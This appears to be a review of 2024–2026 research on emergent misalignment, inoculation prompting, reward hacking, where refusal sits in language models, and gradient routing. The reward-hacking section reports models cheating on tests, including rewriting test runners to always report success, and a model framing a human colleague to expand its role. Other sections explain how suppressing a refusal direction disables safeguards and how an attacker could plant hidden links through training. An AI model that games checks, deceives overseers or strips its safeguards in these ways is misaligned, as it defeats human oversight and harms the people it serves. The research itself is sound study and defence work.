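### Explaining the bad behavior away

Inoculation prompting is meant to keep narrow fine-tuning from causing broad misalignment. The developer adds to each training example an instruction to show the unwanted trait, trains on the same answers, and removes the instruction when people use the model.

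In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tried this on harmless traits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to math questions that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. An instruction about capitals had the opposite effect.

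They then used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. Broad misalignment nearly disappeared, and the models kept the narrow behavior, such as writing insecure code, even without the instruction. An instruction that described the flawed code also worked, but a similar one that only said the model writes code did not.

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising and so reduces the pressure to change the model broadly. Training raises the model's score for a word in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. If an instruction raised p from 0.01 to 0.60, that factor would fall from 0.99 to 0.40.

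One of their experiments supports this account. They taught a small model to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculations after this training but not before. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper by Wichers and colleagues with the same main title, reports that instructions work better when they bring out the unwanted trait more strongly. Bringing out the trait can be hard with models that refuse. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), many of the instructions tested failed to do so, and an instruction to play a "villainous and wicked advisor" worked best.

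The method seems to partly hide the trait instead of removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, retested GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code that users had asked for. They confirmed that the models were almost never misaligned on the standard questions. When they reworded the questions to resemble the classroom requests in the training data, the misalignment rate rose to 7.1 percent. For GPT-4o, it was only 0.3 percent.

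Inoculated models gave misaligned answers under instructions as harmless as a request to be truthful, although neither the original model nor one trained on secure code did so. In another test, the researchers trained models to answer as Hitler would and inoculated them with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without any instruction, the inoculated models almost never claimed to be Hitler. When given the inoculation instruction again, they did so nearly 100 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for models trained without it. They sometimes claimed to be Hitler even when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters.

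Diluting the bad data had similar results. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

In these cases, training had made the broad trait depend on a cue rather than removing it. Inoculation still reduces harm in everyday use, but a developer who tests only with ordinary questions could conclude that a trait is gone when the right cue would bring it back. Training on answers the model had written itself, or including its reasoning, reduced the problem but did not reliably eliminate it.

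### Training beneath a frozen adapter

An independent researcher tried to weaken the link before any harmful fine-tuning takes place. The method reverses the usual roles of the base model and the adapter:

1. Train an adapter on bad medical advice, which makes the model broadly misaligned.
2. Freeze the adapter and train the base weights underneath it. Half the batches have the adapter attached and half don't. In both cases, the model has to match the original model's behavior on ordinary, non-medical prompts.
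3. Discard the adapter, train a new one on the altered base model, and repeat.

The training minimizes D(W + A) + D(W), where W is the base weights, A is the frozen adapter, and D measures the difference from the original model's behavior on ordinary prompts. The first term trains the base weights to cancel the adapter's broad effects, and the second keeps the model's behavior close to the original without the adapter. This is a version of the proposal to include a trial edit in the training loss, with harmful fine-tuning as the edit.

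The researcher ran five rounds on a model with 7 billion parameters, then tested it by fine-tuning new adapters on three kinds of bad advice:

| New adapter's training data | Broad misalignment before (%) | After (%) | Bad advice in the same field before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 26 | 11 | 56 | 46 |
| Financial | 50.9 | 26 | 90.3 | 91.9 |
| Extreme sports | 21.5 | 8.9 | 89.5 | 90.8 |

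Broad misalignment fell by about half or more in every row, although the training had used only medical adapters. The models learned to give bad financial and sports advice as readily as before, so the method weakened the link between narrow bad advice and broad misalignment without making the models harder to train in general. The method therefore offers little protection against someone who wants a model that gives bad financial advice.

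All three datasets contain advice in much the same format. The researcher did not report a test on insecure code, and did not measure side effects on other good behavior.

The same method can create links between behaviors. In one experiment, the researcher trained a base model to express a love of owls whenever it had an adapter attached that made it write in capitals. Afterwards, the model also favored owls in other situations that made it write in capitals, such as after a few examples in capitals, but not when an instruction asked for capitals. In another experiment, the researcher linked owls to bad financial advice. The model then named owls as its favorite animal 91.7 percent of the time with new financial adapters, and 64.2 and 74.2 percent of the time with adapters trained on the other two kinds of bad advice. The love of owls had become linked to misalignment in general, not just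 to finance.

In principle, a developer could use such links to protect a model, for example by training it so that harmful fine-tuning also makes it less capable. An attacker with access to the base model's training could also use them to plant something harmful.

### Misalignment learned from reward hacking

The experiments so far mostly used examples that researchers had written to be harmful. Reward hacking is a more realistic source of misalignment, because models can discover it during ordinary reinforcement learning. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on its programming tasks became broadly misaligned, sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious users. Attempts to reproduce this in 2026 had very different results.

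*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) is a reproduction from the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers trained four open models on programming contests with three known flaws in the scoring. In one setting, the instructions described the flaws and told the models not to exploit them. In another, the researchers first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the flaws.

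Many of the models learned to cheat, but misalignment was inconsistent. Among the runs listed as most misaligned with instructions alone, misalignment averaged 4 to 6 percent across tests. One model trained on the documents reached 12.8 percent, mostly because of one scenario in which a trading assistant can frame a human colleague to expand its own role. The model did this in 65 percent of trials.

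In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no broad misalignment after training Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on a wide range of flawed programming tasks without telling the models about the flaws. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and in some tasks it replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. Both models also cheated more on some unfamiliar tasks. But their scores on tests of character and sabotage hardly changed, even when they cheated despite instructions that called it profoundly unsafe.

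Both models were capable of broad misalignment, since fine-tuning on written examples produced it. Yudelson and Ivanov think reinforcement learning taught the models a set of tricks instead of a general disposition, but they caution that their training may have been too weak to teach one. One reader pointed out that the models could be misaligned only under certain conditions, which the standard tests would miss.

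In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and gave it hints about how to cheat. The model became clearly more misaligned in runs where it learned to cheat, but not in runs where it didn't. An instruction that described cheating as acceptable prevented the misalignment but not the cheating.

Before teaching the model to cheat, Jose and Stastny also tried to change its beliefs by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then defended this view in conversation, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents. The model's stated view of cheating therefore poorly predicted how learning to cheat would affect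 it.

Models trained on documents that linked cheating to particular ethical stances expressed those stances after they learned to cheat. As in the frozen-adapter experiments, creating a new link was easier than breaking an old one.

These studies may conflict because hints or documents about cheating activate what the model has already learned about cheaters, whereas Yudelson and Ivanov's models had to find the flaws themselves. But the studies also used different models, tasks and amounts of training, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. Wang and colleagues reported an intermediate result in 2025, in which reward hacking on real programming tasks led to more deception and sabotage of oversight but not to broad misalignment. Developers could also try to confine the cheating to a removable part of the model during training, which is the aim of a later experiment with adapters.

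### How broad the effect is

In several 2026 papers, researchers accept that the effect exists but question how general it is. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training data in the original model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, models gave less harmful answers to prompts farther from the training data. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, using the layer that gave the best result for each. Betley and colleagues had similarly found more misaligned answers when a question shared the format of the training data.

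Format alone had a large effect. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Switching from advice to code reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5 percent.

They also found that misalignment does not always correspond to the same direction in a model's activity. In one model, the directions learned from medical and financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated), but those learned from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. This is a problem for plans to remove misalignment by deleting one direction. It doesn't refute the OpenAI experiments, since a persona feature can control misalignment in GPT-4o without having an exact counterpart in every model.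 Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model switches completely to an evil character, because models told to act evil did so no matter how far a prompt was from the training data.

The speed of recovery is also in doubt. Wang and colleagues reported that about 200 good examples suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a similar recovery after 40 examples, but their good answers were much longer than their bad ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. They tested one model, so Wang and colleagues' result may still hold, but it needs the same length control.

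The most systematic comparison comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, who fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each. They measured eight kinds of bad behavior, excluding questions from the same field as the training data, and scored each change as

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A score of 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. For example, a rise in deception from 60 to 77 percent scores 0.17/0.40 = 0.425, because the largest possible rise is 40 points. The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The control models, trained on good answers to the same prompts, scored close to zero.

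The two newest models had the lowest scores, which may mean that recent training has weakened the link. But Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the adapters left part of it unchanged, which could also explain its low score. Ministral lost some general ability, so part of its high score may reflect lower-quality answers rather than misalignment. Each combination had only one training run.

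Models with the same overall rate could differ widely in which behaviors changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on Betley's eight questions, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of behavior. Training on insecure code gave a rate of zero on those questions, averaged over the eight models, but still increased discrimination by 0.18. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of research needs stronger evidence before developers and regulators base decisions on it. At a minimum, a developer who wants to know what a fine-tuning run has changed should measure behaviors separately and include questions that resemble the training data.

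### Good behavior spreads too

A small experiment from a Harvard course suggests that good behavior can spread in the same way. A student fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on 6,000 careful answers to bioethics questions, then tested it on environmental policy, where its average alignment score rose from 77.6 to 82.4 out of 100. The evidence is weak because the model's answers also became more coherent, and GPT-4o both wrote the training answers and graded the results. The researcher behind the frozen-adapter method points to a stronger case, in which training Claude to give good advice on ethically difficult situations made it behave better as an agent.

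Developers depend on this kind of spread because they cannot write training examples for every situation a model will meet. If training a model to behave well in medicine did not affect its behavior in finance, they would need to train it separately for each field, and it could behave badly in any field they missed. A model whose character is consistent across situations may be harder to push into bad behavior with an unusual prompt, but one bad influence could also affect more of its behavior.

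Ideally, a link between behaviors would work in only one direction, so that good behavior spreads but bad behavior does not. One reader of the frozen-adapter work suggested training a model so that learning to cheat would trigger a benevolent character, without a benevolent character making it more likely to cheat. The method lets a developer choose the trigger and the response separately, so this could be tested, but the experiments so far have covered only an example involving owls and the weakening of an existing link.

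## Where refusal sits in a trained model

Developers who train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests do not usually specify which part of the network should do the refusing. An ordinary model therefore shows how separable a safeguard is when nobody has tried to separate it. Researchers have looked for refusal in many such models, with results that seem to conflict. Some found it in one direction or a few percent of the neurons, while others found no part of the weights that serves only safety.

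### Recognizing harm and declining

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognize the harm and then decline. Recognition draws on general knowledge, because a model that has no information about nerve agents cannot identify a question about making one as dangerous. Declining might be a separate behavior that works much the same way for every topic. If so, a developer could edit how the model declines without damaging its general knowledge.

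Several studies support a division between harmfulness and refusal inside a model. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work from 2025 that found a separate direction for each in the model's activity. Some prompts that trick a model into complying suppress refusal but leave the harmfulness signal in place.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, traced harm detection and refusal in Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and Indian languages. The harm signal appeared in the middle layers, and its direction was nearly the same in English as in five Indian languages (cosine about 0.9, where 1 means identical). The change in activity that accompanied a refusal was largest in the late layers and almost at right angles to the harm signal (cosine at most 0.10).

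Recognizing harm and declining were still connected in the model. When Kompella and Mahajan strengthened the harm signal throughout the model's answer, it refused 65 percent of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4 percent of harmless ones. The model's weaker refusals in Indian languages therefore seem to come mostly from the step between recognizing harm and declining.

The two steps may also develop at different times. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) followed OLMo-3, whose developers publish versions from throughout its training. The directions for moral content had settled by the end of pretraining, but the later refusal direction had only a weak precursor at that point (cosine 0.155). Suppressing the refusal direction reduced refusals in one test from 25 percent to zero and changed the model's score on moral judgments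 by only 0.02. Refusal in OLMo-3 depended mainly on a narrow signal for harm, but in Llama it drew on broader moral content.

### Evidence for a small location

The best-known evidence for localization is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). It reports that suppressing one direction in a chat model's activations makes the model answer harmful requests, and that strengthening this direction makes the model refuse harmless ones.

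*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) compares models before and after a stage of safety training. Copying the activity of about 20,000 neurons (3 to 6 percent of the total, depending on the model) from the later version into the earlier one recovered more than 90 percent of the later version's safety performance. Copying random sets of the same size recovered significantly less. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) cites other studies that put the share of parameters involved below 1 percent.

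These experiments show that a small part of a model can strongly influence refusal. They do not show that this part does nothing else, or that the model recognizes harm there. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) points out that the neurons in question process one text position at a time and cannot compare words, so they can only transform and stabilize safety signals that other components have already produced.

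A single direction also doesn't fully describe refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals to help with crimes, to answer incomplete questions and to do things the model cannot do. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for different kinds were typically about 53 to 66 degrees apart (cosines of 0.4 to 0.6).

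Even so, strengthening any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, Gemma refused at least 92 percent of both. The choice of direction mostly changed how Gemma worded its refusals. Joad and colleagues attribute this to a core of features shared by all kinds of refusal, plus more specialized features for particular styles and topics.

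Weakening a direction was more selective. With the direction for safety refusals suppressed, the model still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of the prompts that called for a refusal for other reasons, such as missing information. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a similar result in the same model. The directions for refusing harmful requests and for refusing questions about the model itself were about 75 degrees apart, and weakening either one mainly reduced its own kind of refusal.

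A developer who wants a model to answer nurses' questions about drug doses but still refuse to help a poisoner has a harder task. Both refusals are safety refusals, and Joad and colleagues found that the directions for safety refusals are closer to each other than to the directions for other kinds of refusal.

### Weight directions that also serve usefulness

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for directions specific to safety in the weights of five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned (safety-trained) version and found the directions of greatest change. If these directions were specific to safety, harmful fine-tuning should act through them more than harmless fine-tuning.

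Researchers fine-tuned aligned models on math problems or on harmful answers. Both kinds of update lay equally along the alignment directions. When the researchers kept only the part of an update that lay along those directions, it had more effect than a random part of the same size, whether the update taught math or harmful behavior.

An aligned Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters started with 47 percent accuracy in math and a harmfulness score of 1.55 on a scale from 1 to 5. Researchers then fine-tuned it on math problems mixed with harmful answers. When they kept only the part of the update along a random half of the possible directions, math accuracy rose to 52 percent and harmfulness to 1.68. When they kept the part along the main alignment directions instead, both rose further, to 55 percent and 1.80.

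Ponkshe and colleagues also measured how much the main directions of different updates overlapped:

overlap = ‖AᵀB‖² / min(k_A, k_B).

The columns of A and B are the main directions of the two updates, k_A and k_B are the numbers of directions, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The result is 0 if the two sets are at right angles and 1 if they span the same space. All pairs overlapped more than expected by chance. Harmful updates partly undo the alignment updates, but in the aligned models they overlapped most with math updates. In models fine-tuned only on safe answers, the math and safety updates overlapped most.

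This is good evidence against defenses that protect safety by blocking changes along the main alignment directions, since blocking them would also hinder useful learning. It is weaker evidence that no separate refusal mechanism exists, because the method ranks directions by size and a narrow mechanism could be too small to appear near the top. Reblitz-Richardson found OLMo-3's refusal direction among those in which the model's activity varied least. That finding is about activity rather than weights, but a search for the largest changes could easily miss a similar mechanism.

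### Whether different datasets find the same region

If a model has a safety region, researchers should find the same one using different sets of harmful requests. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested this for four published methods of finding such regions. The researchers applied each method to several models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using ten datasets that each covered many kinds of harm. They divided the number of components found in all ten regions by the number found in at least one, so a score of 1 would mean the ten regions were identical.

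They repeated the calculation after removing every component that the same method also selected for ordinary, harmless requests. The ranges below cover the models and settings.

| Method | Components it selects | Overlap of ten regions | Overlap without components used for harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
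| SafeNeuron | Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Adapter weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The fourth published method, counting SNIP and Wanda as two versions of one method, is SafeLayer, which searches for whole layers. Li and colleagues could not get it to identify a unique set.

The scores look low partly because the measure is strict. Suppose each of ten regions has 100 neurons, with 80 shared by all ten regions and 20 unique to that region. Any two regions share 80 percent of their neurons, but the score is 80/(80 + 200) = 0.29. Ten random selections of 1 percent of a model's weights would score almost zero. Most of the results are therefore compatible with a substantial common core.

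The last column is stronger evidence against a safety region. If 50 of the 80 common neurons also served harmless requests, excluding those 50 would reduce the score to 30/(30 + 200) = 0.13, close to the SafeNeuron results. Much of the overlap between datasets seems to come from parts of the model that understand requests in general. The rest depends heavily on the data. For SNIP and Wanda, datasets about similar kinds of harm gave more similar regions, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. For SafeNeuron, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28.

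Freezing such a region before fine-tuning might therefore protect refusals about drugs better than refusals about cybercrime, depending on the examples used to find the region. Li and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about whether freezing these regions preserves safety at all. They suggest that other neurons may take over the function of the frozen ones.

### Shared neurons and different directions

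Two behaviors can use the same neurons and still depend on different directions, as in the networks that Saha and colleagues ablated. Suppose behavior A depends on the sum of two neurons' activity, x + y, and behavior B on the difference, x − y. Removing either neuron damages both behaviors. Removing the difference while keeping the sum eliminates B and leaves A intact. A and B would therefore appear entangled in a search for safety neurons but separate in a search for directions.

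Safety and reasoning appear hard to separate in some Qwen models. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on math, code and other reasoning problems with no harmful content. Afterward, the 3-billion-parameter model fulfilled 20 percent of harmful requests, up from 10 percent, and the 7-billion-parameter model fulfilled 25 percent, up from 13 percent. Earlier research had found that the same neurons supported safety and reasoning, so deactivating them harmed both.

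Zhu and colleagues compared the direction that separates correct from incorrect reasoning with the one that separates refusal from compliance. After they corrected for correlations common to all of the model's activity, the cosine between the two directions was negative throughout the middle and late layers and averaged about -0.13. That is an angle of roughly 97 degrees, so improving reasoning moves the model slightly away from refusal. The fine-tuned models' activity still indicated whether a request was harmful, but the models acted on this information less reliably. Simple classifiers could identify harmful requests from the activity with 98 percent accuracy, but they could no longer predict whether the model would refuse any better than by always guessing the more common outcome.

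Because the two directions are nearly at right angles, Zhu and colleagues could protect one while training the other. They used the loss

L = L_reasoning + γ · average of d²,

where d is how far fine-tuning has moved the model's activity along the safety direction in a chosen set of layers, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The rate of harmful answers returned to 10 percent in the smaller model and fell to 11 percent in the larger one. Accuracy on a graduate-level science test ended 4 and 2 percentage points below that of the original models. In the smaller model, penalizing seven layers did not restore safety, because the shift persisted in later layers, and the researchers had to penalize 14. The original problem did not appear in a larger Qwen model, in Gemma or in Ministral, so this angle may not be typical of language models.

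A wide angle between two directions also does not guarantee that they are independent. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports that a direction for a compliant character had cosines of −0.18 and −0.28 with the refusal direction in two models, yet it still suppressed refusal. Later layers can turn a signal in one direction into a change in another, as they did with Sarvam's harm signal. An angle measured in one layer can therefore suggest that an edit will affect only its target, but confirming this requires an intervention.

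In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) switched off the five features most closely associated with harmful answers to Hindi requests in three models. Harmful answers became less common in all three, but Llama and Qwen, unlike Gemma, also often stopped answering in Hindi. A test of refusal alone would miss this side effect.

The similarity between the harm features and the features for Hindi, which was 0.52 in Llama, 0.54 in Qwen and 0.04 in Gemma, had predicted this difference. After the edit, 76 percent of Llama's answers were fully fluent, compared with 79 percent of Qwen's and 95 percent of Gemma's. In a related test in Vietnamese, Upadhyaya and Sikdar used only safety features at right angles to the language features. The model kept answering in Vietnamese, but harmful answers fell by 12 percent instead of 20. They cannot say whether Gemma's cleaner separation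 comes from its training data, its safety training or its architecture.

### How refusal data shape the safeguard

A safeguard's geometry seems to come at least partly from the wording of the refusals in the training data. Many safety datasets contain refusals that begin the same way, often with "I'm sorry". In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) argues that this repetition helps concentrate refusal in a few dimensions. When every answer starts with the same word, each example pushes the model's activity in a similar direction.

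Labunets measures concentration with the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that carry a comparable share of the variation. For the first words of the refusals in a dataset, it has a simple formula:

stable rank = 1/f,

where f is the share of refusals that begin with the most common first word. If all refusals begin with the same word, the stable rank is 1. With 16 equally common first words, it is 16. If half of the refusals begin with "I", it is only 2, however varied the others are. A developer would therefore have to make the most common opening rarer, since adding a few unusual refusals would barely change the result.

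The stable rank of the model's activity can differ from that of the words, so Labunets tested how the two are connected in a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. In the original model, the activity associated with refusal had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3. Labunets then fine-tuned copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first words, and compared the copies at the point where each first refused at least 60 percent of the questions. Copies trained with more varied first words had a higher stable rank, and suppressing a single direction removed fewer of their refusals.

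This small experiment used one model and did not test attacks on several directions at once, but it suggests that the single refusal direction found in 2024 is partly a product of repetitive training data. Labunets considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defense. *NeuronGuard* (2026) describes a more direct way to spread refusal out. During fine-tuning, the method repeatedly identifies and suppresses the neurons that dominate refusal, which forces the model to rely on others as well.

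Spreading refusal over more dimensions makes it more robust to simple attacks, but may make it harder to edit. A developer can easily find a concentrated safeguard and adjust its overall strength, although the experiments by Joad and colleagues suggest that strengthening it would make the model refuse many more harmless requests. To correct only the refusals that affect nurses, the developer needs dimensions that correspond to kinds of request. Training on varied refusal openings does not provide those dimensions if the openings are unrelated to the request's topic, as in Labunets's experiment. Giving medical refusals their own wording might help, but Labunets did not test that.

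Spreading refusal out also does not tie it to the model's other abilities, as deliberate coupling would.

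## Gradient routing and learning from incomplete labels

The studies in the last section searched finished models for a safeguard whose location nobody had chosen. With gradient routing, developers choose the location before training by setting aside some weights and letting only those weights learn from a particular kind of data. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced the method, mainly to make knowledge removable. Deleting those weights after training should also remove the knowledge.

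### One training step

Suppose a developer sets aside a few neurons in each layer for knowledge about viruses. The weights of those neurons are the removable weights, and the model's other weights are the retained weights. Text about viruses is forget data, which the finished model should be bad at predicting, and other text is retain data. The developer might label the text using a list of keywords or a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories.

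The model first predicts a batch of text using all its weights, as in ordinary training. The training program then computes the gradient for every weight. Finally, a mask multiplies each gradient by a number mᵢ that depends on the batch's label:

wᵢ ← wᵢ − η mᵢ ∂L/∂wᵢ.

In ordinary training, every mask value mᵢ is 1. For forget data, mᵢ is 1 for the removable weights and 0 for the retained weights, so this data updates only the removable weights. Text without a label usually updates every weight. A mask value can also be a fraction, which slows learning, or negative, which changes the weight in a direction that makes the model do worse on that text.

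A model with two weights shows the effect. Let r be a retained weight and f a removable one, and let the model's output on virus questions be r + f. The correct output is 1 and the loss is ½(1 − r − f)², so an unmasked gradient step raises each weight by the learning rate η times the error, 1 − r − f. Both weights start at 0, and η is 0.5.

In ordinary training, the first question raises both weights to 0.5. The output is now correct, but deleting f would leave half of it in r. With routing, the first labeled question raises f to 0.5 and leaves r at 0, and the second raises f to 0.75. Deleting f would then remove everything the model had learned about viruses.

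Suppose the third virus question has no label, so it updates both weights. The error is only 0.25, so each weight rises by 0.125. The output reaches 1 and learning stops, with r at 0.125. If the developer had instead discarded the two labeled questions and trained a model without f on the third, the error would have been 1 and r would have risen to 0.5. Further unlabeled questions would have brought r close to 1.

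This example favors routing because the labeled questions come first. If the steps are small and equal numbers of labeled and unlabeled questions arrive in random order, r ends near 0.33. Routing then reduces how much the retained weight learns but does not stop it from learning.

### Splitting a digit encoder

Cloud and colleagues first tried the method on an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the input from that list. Their autoencoder compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other 16. To check the split, they trained a new decoder to reconstruct the images from only the second half. Its average error per pixel was 0.08 for the digits 5 to 9 and 0.32 for 0 to 4. It produced almost the same blur for every image of 0 to 4.

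Routing produced this split only when combined with a strong penalty on the size of the 32 numbers. A network trained without routing on only the digits 5 to 9, with a similar penalty, came fairly close to the same split (errors of 0.11 and 0.27). Without a penalty, a network trained on only 5 to 9 encoded the other digits just as well as the digits it was trained on. Leaving data out of training therefore does not always prevent a network from learning to encode it, because digits such as 3 and 8 share many strokes. Cloud and colleagues also split a photograph classifier into two halves, but its accuracy fell significantly.

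### Expand, Route, Ablate

For language models, the researchers used a procedure they call Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. Expand the model by adding new neurons to some of its layers.
2. Train it from scratch, routing forget data to the new neurons.
3. Ablate the new neurons, then fine-tune very briefly on retain data to repair the damage.

They tested it on a model with 28 million parameters and 400,000 simple children's stories. The forget data were all the stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodlands, about a fifth of the total. The mask for each word depended on how typical the word was of those stories. "Tree" had the most extreme mask, −0.75 on the original neurons, while "the" trained all neurons normally.

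The experiment compared this procedure with three other methods. Data filtering leaves out the forget data and trains a new model on the rest. If the labels are perfect, filtering is the standard for the other methods to match, since the model has never seen the material. Unlearning starts with a model trained on everything and tries to remove the knowledge. The experiment used RMU, which fine-tunes the model to scramble its internal activity on forget data while preserving it on retain data. DEMix gives each layer two experts, one that processes only the labeled forget stories and one that processes everything else. The developer then deletes the first expert.

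Cloud and colleagues varied the share of forget stories that had labels and treated the unlabeled ones as retain data. Whenever labels were missing, Expand, Route, Ablate raised the loss on forget stories more than any other method, including filtering, and this remained true after they retrained each model on 64 forget stories. With complete labels, RMU initially raised the loss most, but retraining reversed most of its effect, and filtering resisted retraining best.

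The finished model was also worse at ordinary stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed. One story included the sentence "They looked man looked away from a big, searching for a toy." Deleting extra neurons from a control model trained without routing had almost no effect, so routing caused both the forgetting and the damage to ordinary stories.

Preliminary measurements suggest that the original neurons had not merely learned to avoid the word "tree", a possibility raised by the negative masks. Compared with a model that had never seen forget stories, the ablated model was worse at predicting the other words in those stories and better at predicting the words with the strongest routing.

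In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers routed only 20 tokens, including "virus", "influenza" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting the neurons damaged the whole model, raising the loss by about 1.7 on virology text and 1.9 on general web text. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on general text and retrained it on two virology examples. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above it on general text. The virology increase was nearly the same (0.17) when they ignored the 20 routed tokens.

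A rise of 0.18 means that the model gives each correct token about 17 percent less probability on average, so it is far from having lost its knowledge of virology. One reader objected that the comparison was unfair because the retraining used many more examples of general text than of virology. When the researchers retrained on the original mixture instead, the loss on virology text stayed about 0.1 above its starting level, while the loss on general text almost fully recovered.

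### Absorption

Labels are usually incomplete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98 percent of the target text, but more than half of what it flags is harmless. A developer who wants to keep more of the harmless text has to let more hazardous text through.

Cloud and colleagues propose that routing copes with missing labels through absorption, which has three steps:

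1. Routing labeled forget data to some neurons creates features there that are useful for related data too.
2. Those features help predict unlabeled forget data, which reduces the error.
3. Because less error remains, the retained weights learn less from the unlabeled data.

In the two-weight example, f had already reached 0.75 before the unlabeled question arrived, so little error was left to train r. With filtering, there is no f to reduce the error.

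Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, separate two effects that this account combines. First, each unlabeled example causes a smaller update overall, as in the two-weight example. They call this "inoculation" because an inoculation prompt also makes the unwanted answer less surprising during training. They use "absorption" only for the second effect, in which the removable weights receive a larger share of each update.

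The second effect occurs because the gradient of a weight leading out of a neuron is proportional to the neuron's activity. If routing has made a removable neuron respond to tree stories with an activity of 0.9, while a retained neuron responds with 0.1, the removable neuron's outgoing weight gets nine times the gradient for the same error signal.

DEMix cannot benefit from either effect, because it switches off its forget expert for unlabeled text. In the two-weight example, f would be zero for the unlabeled question, so r would learn as much as it does with filtering. In the story experiment, when any forget stories were unlabeled, DEMix models predicted forget stories better after the forget expert was removed. The other expert had trained on far more text, including all the unlabeled forget stories. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*,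 add that DEMix has no shared core, so an expert for a rare subject must learn basic language from very little text.

Some of the early evidence for absorption is indirect. Cloud and colleagues routed the token "California" to one dimension of a model's activity, and the tokens most aligned with that dimension came to include "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". Features learned from labeled data therefore extend to related data, as the first step requires. But related words also have similar representations in ordinary models, and the result does not show that the rest of the model learned less about Oregon.

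### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues changed where the mask acts. Cloud and colleagues had blocked gradients at the outputs of neurons, partway through the backward calculation. This altered the gradients of earlier layers too, and it still let forget data update the weights leading out of the blocked neurons. In the newer method, selective gradient masking, the program computes all the gradients normally and then discards those of the retained weights. It does this in every layer and treats three kinds of data differently:

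| Label | Weights used for the prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Forget | All | Removable only |
| None | All | All |
| Retain | Retained only | Retained only |

The method in the last row trains the model in the form it will have after the deletion. This is similar to the trial edit proposed for the training loss in the section on simulated evolution.

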